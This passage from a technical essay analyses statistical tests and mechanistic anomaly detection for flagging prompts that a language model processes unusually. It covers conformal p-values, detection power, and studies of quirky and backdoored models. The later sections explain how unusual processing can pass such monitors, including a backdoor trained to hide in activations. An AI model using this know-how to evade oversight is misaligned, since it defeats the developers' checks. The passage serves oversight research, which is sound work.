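Kolling and colleagues used the row score only on the layer just before the class scores and left comparisons across layers to future work. *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) compared individual images across the layers of a vision transformer by taking the cosine between an image's activations in two layers. This is possible because all layers of a transformer have the same number of units. Averaged over images, the cosine followed CKA closely. It was near 0 for distant layers and rose as the layers got closer together. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu didn't test whether unusual images stood out.

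### The procedure

1. Before looking at the new prompt, fix the two systems, the layers, the kernel, the threshold and the rule for turning a prompt's tokens into one row of activations.
2. Choose a reference set, for example 5,000 tested prompts, and center all activations by subtracting this set's averages.
3. Choose a calibration set of 999 other tested prompts.
4. For each calibration prompt, list its similarities to the reference prompts in both systems and take the cosine between the two lists.
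5. Score the new prompt in exactly the same way.
6. Count the calibration scores at or below the new prompt's score. If there are $k$ of them among $n$, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

Suppose 12 of the 999 calibration scores are at or below the new prompt's score. Then $p=13/1000=0.013$. With a threshold of 1 percent, the test flags a prompt when $p$ is at most 0.01, so this one passes. It would have failed if nine or fewer calibration scores had been at or below its own. It would also have failed with a threshold of 5 percent, so the developer has to choose the threshold beforehand.

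Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states that if the new input is ordinary and no two scores are equal, the probability of a p-value at or below $\beta$ is at most $\beta$ and at least $\lfloor\beta(n+1)\rfloor/(n+1)$. With 999 calibration inputs and $\beta=0.01$, both limits are 0.01, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 1 percent. The score must treat the calibration inputs and the new input alike, so the calibration and reference sets must be separate. A calibration prompt that was also in the reference set would be compared with itself, while the new prompt would not.

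The guarantee assumes that the new prompt was drawn in the same way as the calibration prompts, which is in doubt for a prompt unlike the tested ones. If the assumption fails, the false-alarm rate can be much higher or lower than 1 percent.

Even when the assumption holds, the rate of 1 percent is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 999, we calculate that the rate will usually lie between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the p-values of several new inputs depend on one another because they share a calibration set. If that set happens to contain few low scores, the test will flag too many prompts for as long as the set is used.

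The number of calibration inputs, $n$, also limits how strong the evidence can be. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that the p-value can never be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. With 999 calibration prompts, the minimum is 0.001, however strange the new prompt is. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would need at least 99,999 calibration prompts.

The calibration set may itself contain prompts that the model processes in the wrong way, since good output doesn't rule this out. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why the test then becomes conservative, meaning it raises fewer false alarms than its threshold allows. It also misses more of the prompts it should flag. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration prompts trigger a faulty procedure and have the 20 lowest scores. A new prompt that triggers the same procedure is equally likely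 to take any of the 21 lowest ranks, and the test flags only the lowest ten. It therefore catches about 48 percent of such prompts, even though they all score lower than every other prompt.

### What a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it flags a prompt the model processes differently. Suppose the model processes 1 prompt in 10,000 differently, the power is 80 percent and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent. Out of a million prompts, we would expect the following.

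| | Model processes the prompt differently | Model processes it like the tested prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 |
| Passed | 20 | 989,901 |

Among the prompts that pass, 20 in 989,921 are processed differently, or about 1 in 50,000. The pass has lowered the probability from 1 in 10,000 by a factor of about five. In general, if $\pi$ is the probability before the test and $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, the probability after a pass is

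$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{power})}{\pi\,(1-\text{power})+(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}.$$

If the power equals the false-alarm rate, the test flags both kinds of prompt equally often, so $1-\text{power}$ and $1-\alpha$ cancel and the probability after a pass is still $\pi$. To lower that probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the developer would need a power of about 99 percent.

Most of the reassurance in the example comes from the starting figure of 1 in 10,000, which the test does not supply. If the prompt came from a group in which the model processed 1 in 10 prompts differently, the probability that it processed this one differently would still be about 1 in 45 after the same pass.

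The table also shows that fewer than 1 percent of the flagged prompts are real cases. Anyone running the test on a million prompts a day would have about 10,000 alarms to investigate. Lowering the threshold would reduce that number, but it would also lower the power, so a pass would be weaker evidence.

### How much power such tests have had

A developer can measure power only on cases where they have arranged for the model to process some inputs differently. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for the row score, but two studies measured detection rates for other scores that compare one input with trusted inputs. Both studied mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag inputs on which a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process.

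Both studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still have low power at a strict threshold. If both groups' scores follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, we can calculate the power at a given false-positive rate from the AUROC.

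| AUROC | Power at a 1% false-alarm rate | Probability after a pass, starting from 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.76 | 9% | 1 in 10,900 |
| 0.85 | 19% | 1 in 12,300 |
| 0.98 | 72% | 1 in 35,000 |

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose fine-tuned two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character like Alice, and by a faulty rule when it named one like Bob. They trained anomaly detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names as examples of normal inputs, then tested whether the detectors could tell the two kinds of prompt apart on harder questions with new names. The developer faces a similar problem, because ordinary new prompts also differ from the tested ones.

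The results varied widely. These are AUROC values averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of character on the last two tasks, so there was a difference to detect. A developer who had measured power only on arithmetic would have greatly overestimated power on questions about cities. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that performance on real tasks could fall to chance.

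They also found that the choice of known cases can make a detector look better than it is. An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, and a detector could do well by noticing that "Alice" was missing. With 16 names of each kind, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

The assumption about calibration inputs can fail. In one of the datasets, a set of science questions, the correct label was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy examples and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones. A threshold set on the easy examples could flag many normal hard ones only because their answers differ. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it compares the hard examples only with one another.

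The other study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), reports much better results with a score that doesn't use activations. The method slightly changes the model's weights many times and records how the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts a given output) changes on the new input and on each trusted input. For the new input, the loss is measured against the model's own output. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together as the weights change. The method flags the new input as anomalous if the average correlation between its loss changes and those of the trusted inputs is low.

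This method needs only one model, and it compares the new input directly with the trusted ones, as the developer's claim requires. Keenan and colleagues tested it on backdoors, which are behaviours a model has learned to show only when its input contains a certain trigger. They compared it with four activation-based detectors.

| Trigger, in Gemma 2-2B | AUROC of the four activation detectors | AUROC of the weight-change score |
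|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |
| A backdoor trained to hide in the activations | 0.37–0.91 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row was trained with a penalty for any difference between its activations on triggered and ordinary prompts. Any test based on the row score also depends on activations, so a model trained this way could probably evade it too.

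The weight-change score performed worse on backdoors that appeared rarely in the training data. Keenan and colleagues rated defences for image classifiers on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 is perfect. Their best method for judging one image at a time scored about 0.93 when 5 percent of the training images carried the trigger, but only 0.63 when 0.1 percent did. They also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a developer could not do without knowing which inputs were anomalous.

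Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because researchers cannot readily obtain models whose abnormal reasoning arose naturally. A backdoor is a separate mechanism deliberately trained into the model, and a fault that arises in ordinary training may share more of its mechanisms with normal processing. If so, power measured on backdoors would overestimate the power to detect such faults. Keenan and colleagues also stress that the developer must trust both the model's mechanisms and its outputs on the trusted inputs, and that such inputs may be hard to obtain.

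### How a differently processed prompt can pass

The row score misses some differences whatever the threshold, including those in directions that the reference set doesn't cover. The design of the test can cause it to miss others.

Each layer of a transformer only adds an update to the residual stream, so most of its output can be a copy of the previous layer's output. *Deja Vu* (2023) measured this in the OPT family of language models. The stream had a much larger norm than the update, so the cosine between the stream before and after an update was close to 1. The cosine between the stream and the update was close to 0.

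If a layer's update is perpendicular to the stream and a tenth as long, the cosine between the stream before and after the update is 0.995, whichever perpendicular direction it points in. The layer could therefore add an update in a completely different direction for the new prompt than for the tested ones without changing the score. Ranking the new prompt's score among the calibration prompts' scores doesn't solve this, because the scores vary mainly with the update's length and hardly at all with its direction.

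Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how similar layers become through the accumulation of updates alone. If all updates have the same covariance and are uncorrelated with one another, the CKA between layer $\ell$ and a later layer $m$ is $\ell/m$. Between layers 31 and 32 this is 0.97, even though layer 32's update is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

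Gahtan and colleagues then summarised the CKA between all pairs of layers as an effective depth, which is 1 if all layers are identical and equals the number of layers if they are unrelated. If the updates are uncorrelated, the effective depth is always below 2. In models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, it was between 1.15 and 2.30. They warn against concluding that most layers do nothing, because the measure describes the accumulated stream, not what each layer computes.

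A developer can reduce the problem by choosing layers further apart, or by using a layer's update instead of the running total as the second system. With the update, the row score depends on whether the new prompt's update is similar to those of the reference prompts it resembled in the first system.

If each prompt's row is the average of its tokens' activations, a change at one token can go unnoticed. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens whose activations have equal length and are perpendicular to one another. If one activation changes to another of the same length, perpendicular to all the original ones, the cosine between the old average and the new one is 199/200, or 0.995. The change is even harder to see when the activations share a common direction, as they usually do. Yet a language model predicts its next word from the last token's activation, so a change there could alter the whole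 answer.

Gahtan and colleagues found that the averaging rule can greatly change effective depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, effective depth was 24 percent below the value for uncorrelated updates when they averaged over all tokens, and 41 percent below it when they excluded the first token. In Gemma-3-12b, it was about 18 percent above that value under one rule and at least 27 percent below it under each of four others.

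The developer could instead score the last token, or score every token and keep the lowest score. The second option requires calibration prompts of similar length, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score low.

A developer who doesn't know where a difference would appear may run the test on every layer. Suppose the model has 32 layers and the tests are independent, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If one failure is enough to flag a prompt, the overall false-alarm rate is 28 percent. If one pass is enough to clear it, a differently processed prompt has a 99.9 percent chance of being cleared, even if each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The layers of a real model are not independent, which reduces both effects but doesn't remove them.

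CKA has the same problem when researchers report only the highest score across pairs of layers, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that correcting each pair separately did not solve it. The correction has to apply to the final statistic. Here, the developer would choose that statistic in advance, for example the lowest row score over ten named layers, calculate it for the new prompt and every calibration prompt, and rank the new prompt's value among the calibration values.

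### Adding a causal test

A row score describes where a prompt's activations lie, but not whether the model uses them to produce its answer. The developer can test this by changing the activations and observing the output. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, replace some of its activations with values from another input or with an average, and run the later layers on the result.

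In the earlier rotation example, the tested inputs lay on axis 1, their variants lay on axis 2, and the model refused a request when axis 1 was positive. Suppose the model also has a later unit that triggers a refusal when axis 2 is positive. It now refuses both the tested input (3, 0) and its variant (0, 3), so the behaviour is the same, and CKA is 1. If the developer sets axis 1 to its average of 0, the model stops refusing the tested input but still refuses the variant, which shows that the two refusals depend on different units.

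Patching every component for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Johnston and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients without running each replacement. For every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), they estimated how much replacing its output would change the model's preference between "Yes" and "No". They then checked whether a prompt's list of effects was unusual compared with those of trusted prompts. The developer could score how unusual the list is and rank that score among calibration scores, as with the row score.

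Detectors based on these effects did no better overall than those based on activations. Among detectors trained only on trusted prompts, the best of each kind had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral, while on Llama the best effect-based detector averaged 0.73 and the best activation detector 0.76. Activation detectors that could also use the unlabelled test prompts did better, reaching 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. But the effect-based detectors provided partly separate evidence. Their results across tasks and layers correlated at 0.60 with those of an activation detector, while the activation detectors the study compared correlated with one another at 0.97 or more. The effect-based detectors sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation detectors failed completely. Simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection.

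Replacing activations also has a limit, because the later layers may produce the expected output from activations that no real input would cause. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, encountered this problem when they joined pairs of 16 small image classifiers by model stitching, the method Almudévar and Ortega used. They expected high accuracy only where the trained map connected layers at similar depths, but accuracy was high whenever the first network's layer came from the same relative depth as the second's or deeper, even when the layers were far apart.

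One explanation is that the deeper layers still contained all the information that the earlier ones needed. Another is that the map had learned to produce artificial activations that led to the right class without resembling the receiving layer's normal input. Hernandez and colleagues tried to decide between these explanations by measuring how far the map's output was from the normal activations, but the result was inconclusive.

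Copying activations directly from a tested prompt avoids the trained map, but the resulting mixture of copied and original activations may still never occur in use. The result also covers only the components the developer replaced. A new prompt could depend on the same refusal unit as the tested prompts and also trigger another mechanism that none of them triggers. Patching the refusal unit would then have the expected effect, and the developer would miss the other mechanism.
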